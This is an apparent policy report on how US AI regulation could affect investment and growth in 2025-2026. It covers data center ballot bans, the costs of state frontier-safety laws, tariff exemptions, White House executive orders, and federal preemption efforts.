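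The evidence from share prices is ambiguous. Press reports gave possible regulation as only one of the causes of the sell-off on November 5, 2026. A week earlier, Alphabet's shares had fallen almost 13% in a day because its results missed forecasts. The company lost $500 billion in market value, on what Chittum describes as its worst trading day ever. AI shares can fall a long way without any news about regulation, so one bad day after an election is poor evidence of what investors think a cap would cost.

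A cap would probably have a smaller effect than this arithmetic implies. Data centers also run finished models for customers, so capacity planned for training could serve users instead, at least while demand exceeds supply. A cap set well above the largest planned training run might not worry investors. And a slowdown that applied to every competitor could benefit some shareholders, because their companies would no longer have to spend so much to keep up with rivals. Capex would then fall while some share prices rose, which would hurt construction but might support consumer spending.

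### Data centers on the ballot

Siting rules restrict investment more directly than any duty on developers, and they are spreading quickly. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Granville, approved outright bans, and four others banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts.

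At $40 billion per gigawatt, a 25-megawatt AI data center would cost about $1 billion. The partial bans therefore allow substantial projects but exclude the giant sites that account for much of the boom.

Voters' concerns about data centers were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control, while *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility costs and pollution. None of these concerns is about what AI models might do, so the votes are poor evidence of support for safety rules.

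A local ban does not necessarily reduce national investment. Some of the Illinois questions were only advisory, and a developer can often take a rejected project to another county. The hyperscalers published their latest spending plans just before the election, so those plans don't reflect any response to the results.

Suppose voters stopped a one-gigawatt project on which the company would otherwise have spent the full $40 billion in one year. That is about 5.5% of what the four largest spenders plan to spend in 2026, and hundreds of times the fines in the earlier example. If three-quarters of the money would have gone to imports, the loss to GDP would be about $10 billion, or 0.03%. Many projects would have to be canceled to slow national growth noticeably, although losing one might disrupt a county's budget.

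Statewide limits would be harder to avoid. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, Trapnell reports. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. At the state's 6.25% rate, losing the exemption would add about $1.6 billion to the price of $26 billion in equipment. That would burden a single project far more than all three safety laws together, yet Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws left most data center rules out of its proposed preemption.

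### The industry's best case

Companies have better arguments against state safety rules than the cost of compliance. One is that more states are passing their own rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note by the law firm Skadden, describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Another firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), says parts of the New York law depart markedly from California's.

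So far the laws mostly duplicate each other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programs to need only modest adjustments for Illinois. A company can meet both the 15-day and the 72-hour deadlines by reporting within 72 hours everywhere. If all 50 states passed such laws and each cost the full $562,000, the total would be $28 million, or 0.014% of Alphabet's capex. The laws would conflict if one state required something that another prohibited, such as a safeguard that the second state treated as unlawful censorship. A developer might then have to build separate versions of a model.

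Uncertainty about future rules is a more serious objection. New York's supervising office may consider additional reporting requirements, and Illinois added audits less than a year after California passed a law without them. An investor might reasonably see today's requirements as the first step toward a power to block models. But legislators have also weakened some proposals. California's SB 53 is much weaker than the earlier SB 1047, which would have required audits, and New York removed its ban on risky deployments. The three states also let developers meet some reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent, which would reduce duplication if Congress or a federal agency created one.

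AI laws that cover the many businesses using AI, and not only the handful of frontier developers, could be expensive for those businesses. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* warns of billions of dollars in costs across the economy, though it calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". These laws might reduce investment indirectly, if businesses adopted AI more slowly and bought less computing power.

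Another fear is that safety rules will drive capital abroad. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, argues that New York has no practical way to enforce its law against a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States, so the law might burden only American companies. This is a fair criticism of enforcement, but an American lab would gain little by leaving, because the law covers any model that operates in New York, wherever its developer is based. Moving the data centers would also be hard, since few countries can supply gigawatts of power quickly and chip export controls limit where a company can build. A national cap on training, however, could make a move worthwhile if another country with enough power and chips had no such cap.

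### Whether an accident would cost more than the rules

Supporters of regulation reply that a serious accident could reduce investment more than safety rules would. Their usual example is nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators misread the situation. Little radiation escaped, but federal regulators stopped issuing new operating licenses for about a year and imposed costly new requirements on reactors nationwide. The plant's undamaged second reactor stayed shut until 1985. American utilities did not order a new reactor for nearly three decades.

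Three Mile Island is a weaker example than it sounds because the decline in reactor orders was already under way. Orders had peaked in 1973 and nearly stopped by 1975, as electricity demand grew more slowly and construction costs and interest rates rose. Utilities had also canceled dozens of projects before the accident, which mainly raised the cost of reactors still under construction and made a recovery less likely.

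Both sides of the AI debate can use this history. Much of the accident's cost to the industry came from the rules that followed it, which supports the view that strict regulation deters investment. But regulators wrote those rules quickly, for a frightened public, and applied them to companies that had done nothing wrong. An AI developer that wants to avoid such rules therefore has a strong interest in preventing its competitors' accidents as well as its own. The federal government already licensed nuclear power before 1979, so rules do not always prevent accidents.

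An AI accident might do less lasting damage to investment than a nuclear accident. A lab can withdraw a model within hours, and the data center can run a different one the next day, whereas a damaged reactor is useless. But labs train their models in similar ways, so a failure at one could raise doubts about the others. AI investors can also react much faster than utilities could, because companies replace their servers every few years and decide on new orders each quarter.

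A rough calculation shows which rules the accident argument can justify on investment grounds alone. Suppose an accident would reduce the four largest spenders' capex by 25% for a year, or about $185 billion. A rule that cut the annual chance of an accident from 2% to 1% would protect an expected $1.85 billion of investment a year. These probabilities are invented. Disclosure and audits cost far less than $1.85 billion, and would pay for themselves even if they lowered the chance by only 0.02 percentage points, which would protect $37 million a year. A cap on training that reduced capex by 10%, or $74 billion, would reduce investment by more than it protected, even if it eliminated the risk. Its supporters would have to justify it by the lives and property it might save.

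## The growth argument in White House AI policy

The Trump administration opposed AI regulation before economists had published any estimate of how much AI was adding to growth in 2025. Its officials first justified the policy by citing American leadership and competition with China. The growth argument became prominent late in 2025, mainly through David Sacks, and officials have always given other reasons alongside it.

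### What officials did in 2025

President Biden's main order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American AI dominance. Agencies that could not undo a rule immediately had to grant every exemption it allowed in the meantime.

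Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days. Sacks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote it, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by Georgetown University's research center CSET. The White House released the plan on July 23, 2025. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for agencies to look for regulations that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission opened under Biden. The commission enforces general laws, so the review could relieve AI companies of duties under laws that are not specific to AI.

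The plan does discuss safety. It says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", which makes it hard to predict what a given system will do. It proposes research, government guidelines for testing models and a hackathon to find vulnerabilities, but none of these requires developers to do anything.

On the same day, Trump signed an order to speed up data center construction, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Officials can also designate other projects. At $40 billion per gigawatt, $500 million pays for only about 12.5 megawatts of AI data center, so most large projects should qualify. The order promises them several kinds of help:

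- The Commerce Department is to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what a project produces.
- The Interior, Energy and Defense departments are to offer federal land, including sites on military bases.
- The Environmental Protection Agency is to change pollution regulations that slow projects down, and to identify contaminated sites that developers could reuse.
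- Wildlife agencies are to assess common construction activities for the next ten years together, instead of project by project.

Federal law requires an environmental review of "major federal actions", which can include financing a private project. Under the order, agencies presume that support below half of a project's cost doesn't give the government enough control to make the project a major federal action. A developer with a $2 billion project could therefore normally borrow $900 million from the government without the loan triggering a review.

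Biden had also tried to attract data centers. Days before leaving office, he signed his own order on AI infrastructure, which Trump's order revoked. Yet Biden had imposed reporting duties on frontier developers, so the desire for data centers can't by itself explain why Trump removed those duties.

### Tariff exemptions for AI hardware

Trump has imposed tariffs on a wide range of imports but has largely spared data center equipment. His "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2, 2025 exempted semiconductors. Nine days later, the memorandum *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257* (White House, 2025) specified which products counted as semiconductors. They included computers, computer parts and smartphones, according to RegFollower (2025), which notes that the memorandum did not explain the decision.

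A tariff on chips themselves followed in January 2026. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) put a 25% duty on certain advanced computing chips and products containing them. Trump acted on a finding that dependence on foreign chips threatened national security, since the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. But the duty does not apply to chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, government use, or most consumer and industrial products.

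This exemption is worth a lot of money. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with almost none of them paying the duty. If all of them had paid 25%, the bill would have been

0.25 × $143.2 billion = $35.8 billion

in six months, or about $72 billion a year. That is an upper estimate for the January tariff, which covers only a narrow range of chips. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from a technology trade association, puts the cost of extending chip and server tariffs to data centers at about $180 billion a year. The figure is two and a half times as large, so CCIA must be assuming a higher rate, more products, rising imports or costs beyond the duty itself.

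A 25% duty on the $26 billion of servers and networking equipment in a one-gigawatt site would add $6.5 billion to the site's cost. The highest estimate of the first-year cost of complying with New York's safety law is $562,000, less than a ten-thousandth of that. An administration that wanted to keep investment high would therefore care far more about the tariff exemption than about disclosure rules, and the exemption fits the growth explanation well.

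But Trump has been open to changing the exemption. He asked for a review of the data center chip market by July 1, 2026, to help him decide whether to change the tariff, and he raised the possibility of much broader chip tariffs after trade negotiations ended. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* covered a report that officials might scrap the exemption. According to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026), the exemption was still in force on August 27 and the government had not published the review. Considering such a change suggests that the administration cares about more than next year's GDP. It might accept slower data center construction to get chip factories built in the United States.

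### The reasons officials gave

The official documents justify these measures in broad terms:

| Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Order against Biden's AI policies, January 2025 | AI dominance, to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" |
| Wider tariff exemption for electronics, April 2025 | None given |
| Deregulation in the AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "To maintain global leadership in AI" |
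| Faster data center permits, July 2025 | "national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership" |
| Tariff exemption for data center chips, January 2026 | To "accelerate AI innovation in the United States" |

Two of these reasons mention the economy, both times alongside national security. None mentions GDP growth or the danger of a slump. The January 2025 order also says that AI systems should be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a further reason unrelated to the economy or national security.

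Vice President JD Vance came closer to the growth argument in a speech in Paris in February 2025. He said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He also said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance was making a claim about what rules do to an industry, which is the step the growth argument depends on most. But the claim is hard to dispute because "excessive" leaves open which rules would do the damage.

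The Action Plan's own growth argument is about using AI, not building data centers. According to the White House's page for *America's AI Action Plan*, "Ultimately, it is the uses of technology that create economic growth." In the plan itself, officials identified slow adoption by large organizations as the main bottleneck. They blamed complex regulation, but also distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If they were right, some rules could speed up growth. A hospital that doesn't trust an AI system might buy it once an independent auditor has checked the developer's safety claims.

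### The administration's case

Officials' main argument has been about China. Trump called technological dominance a "national security imperative" in the plan's preamble (Washington Examiner, *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*, 2025). When he presented the plan, he called the contest with China "a fight that will define the 21st century", according to DIGIT. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he had shortened the argument to "Whoever wins AI, wins".

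This is a serious argument. If advanced AI gives a country a large military advantage, being second could be dangerous, and an American law would not slow down a Chinese laboratory. A president who believed this could reject a cap on AI training even if it cost the economy nothing. The argument also explains much of the support for data centers, since a country needs computing power to stay ahead.

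The China argument is much weaker against the state safety laws, which cost little and don't delay models. California's requirement that developers describe their protections against theft should even help keep American models out of Chinese hands.

Sacks has also made two arguments that do not depend on China or growth. In September 2026, after leaders of the largest labs had called for a coordinated slowdown, he suspected Anthropic's chief executive of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. He also wrote that AI companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, so they have a motive to be careful without new rules. That motive is real, but it weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. A lab worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, even if an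 accident costs others several times as much.

The first argument is somewhat persuasive against expensive licensing, but less so against the state laws, because their revenue threshold exempts new rivals from the heavier duties.

### "We can't afford to go backwards"

In November 2025, Sacks made the growth argument in a post on X without mentioning leadership or China. According to Asianet Newsable, he cited a Wall Street Journal report that attributed nearly half of GDP growth in the first half of the year to AI-related investment. He warned that a reversal would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards", the outlet reported.

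Some readers thought Sacks was building a case for a bailout of AI companies. He replied the next day that he opposed a bailout and did not believe one was needed. But if the country must avoid a fall in AI investment, that is a reason to rescue the industry as well as a reason not to regulate it. Sacks accepted only the argument against regulation. This is consistent if he thought bad policy was the main threat to investment, but investors can also lose confidence for other reasons, as they did in the fall of 2026.

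Sacks also made the argument when he met technology executives and lawmakers toward the end of his time as adviser. He attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Bove cites. He left the post in March 2026. In his strongest statement, made that May when he no longer spoke for the government, he said that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He conceded that AI might be unpopular in polls but pointed out that economic growth is popular.

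Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, spent months promising a "blockbuster" 2026 driven by manufacturing investment and new jobs across the country, Bove reports, and predicted a "liftoff" for American manufacturing in 2026 and 2027. In that forecast, AI would be one source of growth among several, so losing some of the growth from AI would matter less. The jobs had not arrived by May. Manufacturing lost nearly 110,000 jobs in 2025, and the whole economy added only 156,000. Weakness in the rest of the economy strengthened Sacks's argument because it left growth more dependent on AI.

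### Does the conclusion follow?

As an argument against regulation, Sacks's reasoning has three parts:

1. If AI investment collapsed, the economy could fall into recession.
2. The proposed rule would make AI investment collapse.
3. Therefore the rule could cause a recession.

The growth figures that Sacks cites support only the first part, and they overstate it. The 75% share of growth in early 2026 is a gross figure, and Soto and colleagues' estimate for the same quarter is 35% after subtracting imports. Even taken at face value, 75% does not imply a halt. The economy was growing at a 2.0% annual rate, so if AI investment had stopped rising and nothing else had changed, growth would have been

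(1 − 0.75) × 2.0% = 0.5%

This would have been a poor quarter, but the economy would still have grown.

A recession is still possible if AI investment collapses. Furman estimates that spending on data centers and their equipment totals about $840 billion a year, and that roughly 75% of the above-trend part goes to imports. If the same share of all the spending goes to imports, ending it would reduce American output by about $210 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. A 30% fall in share prices could also reduce consumer spending by 0.4% to 1.8% of GDP. The combined loss would be 1.0% to 2.4% of GDP, compared with GDP growth of 2.2% in 2025, and layoffs could increase the loss. Sacks was therefore right that a collapse would be dangerous, although at the higher estimates most of the loss would come from falling share prices.

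The second part depends on the rule. A rule that reduced spending by 1% would cut companies' orders by $8.4 billion. American producers would lose about $2.1 billion of that, and GDP would be less than 0.01% smaller. Disclosure or audit requirements seem likely to reduce spending by far less than 1%, while a strict limit on training could reduce GDP by far more. Sacks warned about slowing or stopping AI progress. His warning carries some weight against proposals that would do that, but it has almost no bearing on a duty to report accidents.

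The risk of a collapse can also justify more regulation, though of a different sort. If so much depends on one kind of investment, officials might want to limit how much pension funds and insurers lend to data center developers, so that a fall in demand for AI does less damage.

### The order of June 2, 2026

In 2026 the White House moved some way toward reviewing frontier models before their release because it was concerned about hacking. AI models can find previously unknown software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out complex attacks with little human help, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026). The government and its critics therefore had a specific, non-ideological threat to discuss.

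The administration hesitated first. It had an order ready in late May and had invited AI executives to the signing, but abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2. In the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

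1. The National Security Agency (NSA) develops a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
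4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defenses before the public gets it.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it also met the hacking threshold. The three state laws cover both hacking and biological weapons.

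The order opens with a short version of the growth argument. Trump credited his administration with unleashing "economic investment in AI" by cutting constraints on developers, then acknowledged "new national security considerations" that required action. Lathrop GPM's legal alert *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) treats the order as building on Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. So the administration presented the review as an addition to its policy of light regulation.

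**The length of the review.** The main change between the May draft and the signed order was the time allowed. The draft gave the government up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order says 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. To see what this was worth, take a lab whose one-gigawatt site loses $4.3 billion of equipment value a year, and suppose that a fifth of the servers stand idle while the government examines a model:

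| Review period | Equipment value lost |
|---|---|
| 14 days | $33 million |
| 30 days | $71 million |
| 90 days | $212 million |

Cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 would save such a lab about $141 million per model in equipment costs. Releasing the model two months earlier could bring in much more than that in revenue. The change is some evidence of ordinary lobbying, since companies had asked for a shorter period and got one. But a president worried about China or growth would also want a short review.

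The voluntary design fits the prediction that officials who must act will choose the version investors mind least. But the White House did have stronger powers. Garekar reports that in the same month it used export control law to ban two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

On August 3, two days after the 60-day deadline, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalized the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Without the text, people outside the government and the companies can't tell what developers agree to by taking part, or what happens if the NSA finds something alarming. Investors can't estimate the framework's cost either, though they have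 less to worry about from a secret voluntary framework than from a public mandatory one.

### Trump's statements in fall 2026

In September 2026, Trump rejected the case for regulation altogether. On September 14 he called the lab leaders' concerns about AI "a hoax" in a live phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

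The question about bankruptcy has the same weakness as Sacks's argument. A strict enough limit on new models could bankrupt a lab, but audits and incident reports could not. Trump's other statements that week were about competition. He told reporters in Ireland, "We're leading China in AI," and he wanted to keep it that way.

His tone then changed. On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Putting an intelligence official in charge suggests that he saw the remaining problem as security, as he had in June. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, but he attached no condition about investment or jobs.

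Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails he meant were voluntary reviews and cybersecurity measures, but he has not said where guardrails end and robust regulation begins. It is unclear from the remarks whether he would sign a federal law requiring audits.

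The next day, Trump announced a plan to tax American companies that build data centers abroad, which would directly restrict AI companies' investment (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*). The tax could lower the companies' profits and share prices, which suggests that Trump wants the construction and computing power to be in the United States, and not only to please investors.

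## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Republican leaders and the White House have tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of their proposals. The White House has also used lawsuits, funding conditions and federal agencies, with more limited effects.

### How preemption works

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can override state law by writing that states may not regulate a subject. Even when Congress doesn't mention state law, a court can set a state law aside if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or if Congress has regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room.

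If Congress required AI developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and wrote nothing about the states, a state's 24-hour deadline would probably remain in force, because a company that reports within 24 hours obeys both laws. If Congress also barred states from setting reporting rules, the state could no longer enforce its deadline.

An executive order can't override state law, because it is an instruction from the president to federal officials. A federal agency can override state law by issuing a regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president who wants to get rid of a state law has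 to persuade a court to strike it down, the state to repeal it or Congress to override it.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred state and local governments, with some exceptions, from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget, so they rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

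Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state rules would burden developers and help China. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The proposal was unusually broad, applying to state rules on hiring software and deepfakes as well as frontier models, and it offered no federal rules to replace them.

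The vote left states free to keep regulating AI. That month, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed adding more transparency requirements for frontier developers to SB 53, and New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). If the moratorium had become law, neither state could have enforced its safety rules until 2035.

### "This Growth Engine"

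House Republican leaders tried again that November. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) reported that Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put preemption into the defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so a member who objects to one provision usually has to accept it or vote against the whole bill.

On November 18, Trump endorsed the idea in a social media post. He began by writing that AI investment was helping to make the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, but that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine". Insurance Journal's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) summarized this as a warning about a technology critical to the economy. Trump also complained that some states were trying to build "Woke AI", and said a single federal standard could protect children.

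This is the clearest case of a president using the growth argument against state AI rules. Sacks made his own version of the argument six days later.

Trump's timing was good because the newest GDP figures covered the first half of 2025, when technology investment accounted for nearly all growth before subtracting imports. But *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, disputed his claim that the economy was the world's hottest. His claim about the states was even weaker. California's safety law had not taken effect and New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act, so the laws could have slowed investment only through companies' expectations, and those companies were raising their spending plans.

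SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) notes that the attempt failed. Trump then turned to an executive order.

### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens with national security, economic security and "dominance". He objected to state laws on the grounds that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups, that some states require companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate conduct outside the state. The growth argument appears only briefly, in a sentence crediting his policies with "trillions of dollars of investments across the country".

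Trump emphasized investment when he signed the executive order, telling reporters that "hostile" states could impede the trillions of dollars the country was about to receive as it competed with China (Northey and Clark, 2025, *Trump Goes To War With States Over AI*).

The order relies on four tools:

1. The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.
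2. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose part of their money from a federal broadband program, specifically the funds for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on states not enforcing such laws.
3. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
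4. Two White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress to preempt conflicting state laws.

Each tool has a legal weakness. The task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's pork rules and rejected a broad argument against state laws that affect business elsewhere. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can't attach whatever conditions it likes to money Congress has already granted. Trump acknowledged this limit by ordering the broadband cutoff only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

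A federal threat to withhold broadband money can still work even if a court might rule against it, because a governor who expects to win a lawsuit in three years may prefer to keep the money this year.

### The state rules that section 8 would spare

Section 8 of the order tells the two advisers which state laws their proposal must leave alone. They may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on four subjects:

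- child safety
- "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms"
- the state government's own purchase and use of AI
- "other topics as shall be determined"

The second item is surprising if the aim was to protect investment. Trump told his advisers to spare most siting rules, which restrict investment far more directly than the state safety laws do. But the safety laws mainly require disclosure, and the Commerce Department had to list any laws that forced developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The communications commission was also to consider replacing state disclosure rules.

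The protection for data center rules limits only the proposal to Congress, and Congress can ignore the list. The task force could still sue over a state's data center law if it found legal grounds. The exception for "generally applicable permitting reforms" probably lets the advisers propose faster permits for construction in general, which could override some state delays.

The White House kept the exemption in its March 2026 proposal. The *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress not to preempt state zoning laws or states' authority over where AI infrastructure goes. It called for faster federal permits for data centers, but also for protecting households from higher electricity bills caused by those centers.

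This could be consistent with a concern for growth for several reasons. Officials may have thought siting rules did little harm, because developers can often build elsewhere. Very few communities had banned data centers by December 2025, and it was almost a year before voters approved dozens of restrictions. State laws on data center infrastructure also include the tax breaks that attract developers, which a growth-minded White House would want to keep. Trump had already offered developers federal land, where local zoning matters less.

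A simpler explanation is political. States and towns have traditionally controlled zoning, and Republican governors and members of Congress would have had trouble defending a federal law that forced data centers on their voters. If this is why officials left siting rules alone, they gave up some protection for investment to avoid a fight, and attacked state safety rules because those had fewer defenders. The China argument explains the exemption no better than the growth argument does, since the United States also needs data centers to stay ahead of China.

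### Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission

The order named one state law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which banned "algorithmic discrimination" by AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Trump objected that the law might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, a complaint unrelated to investment or catastrophic risk.

Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law. The state rewrote it before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, Broadband Breakfast reports. The new version mainly requires companies to notify people, and EPIC complained that it drops many important safety and testing requirements.

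This was the administration's most tangible success, but it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025, so they might have weakened it without the lawsuits. Because no court ruled, other states also did not learn whether the federal government's legal arguments would succeed.

The FTC acted more slowly. Its statement was due in March 2026, but the commissioners did not vote until July 1, and then only to seek comments on a draft. The legal theory is that a state law could require a company to change a model's accurate answer, which would deceive the customer and so violate the federal ban on deception. In the draft, the FTC described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with the federal scheme.

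Even if courts accepted this theory, it would barely affect the frontier safety laws. A duty to publish a safety plan or report a dangerous incident doesn't change a model's answers to users. EPIC rejects the theory and told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

### The White House proposal of March 2026

In its March framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. But they could not regulate AI development, which officials called "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". They also could not penalize a developer when someone else used its model to break the law.

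Officials also advised against creating any new federal body to regulate AI. They asked that national security agencies understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, but proposed no federal safety duties for developers in place of the state ones. PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reported that some safety advocates wanted influential Republicans to hold out for protection against catastrophic risks, which the framework did not address.

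The framework describes growth as a benefit that data centers should bring to communities and AI should bring to workers. Its part on state laws gives competitiveness and "global AI dominance" as the reasons. CFO Dive quotes the White House making the same case, that conflicting state laws would undermine innovation and American leadership.

The framework quickly stalled. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) called it a list of priorities that would be "incredibly hard" to pass even with Republicans in control, because disagreements over AI don't follow party lines. Many Republicans supported preempting state AI laws in principle but disagreed about what should replace them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, for example, wanted "one federal rulebook," but her draft, described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, would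 put a duty of care on AI developers and end the legal shield that protects online platforms from liability for their users' posts.

### Three years of preemption

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but would also impose national safety duties. Companies would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed outside organizations to check their precautions. Preemption would end after three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office.

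The time limit was meant to make Congress return to the subject, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If Congress did nothing before the limit expired, states could regulate again. Trahan's office also said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws by adopting similar duties nationally, and simply preempt others, such as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between these two groups. States would lose the power to set their own rules in both cases, though their attorneys general could help enforce the federal ones.

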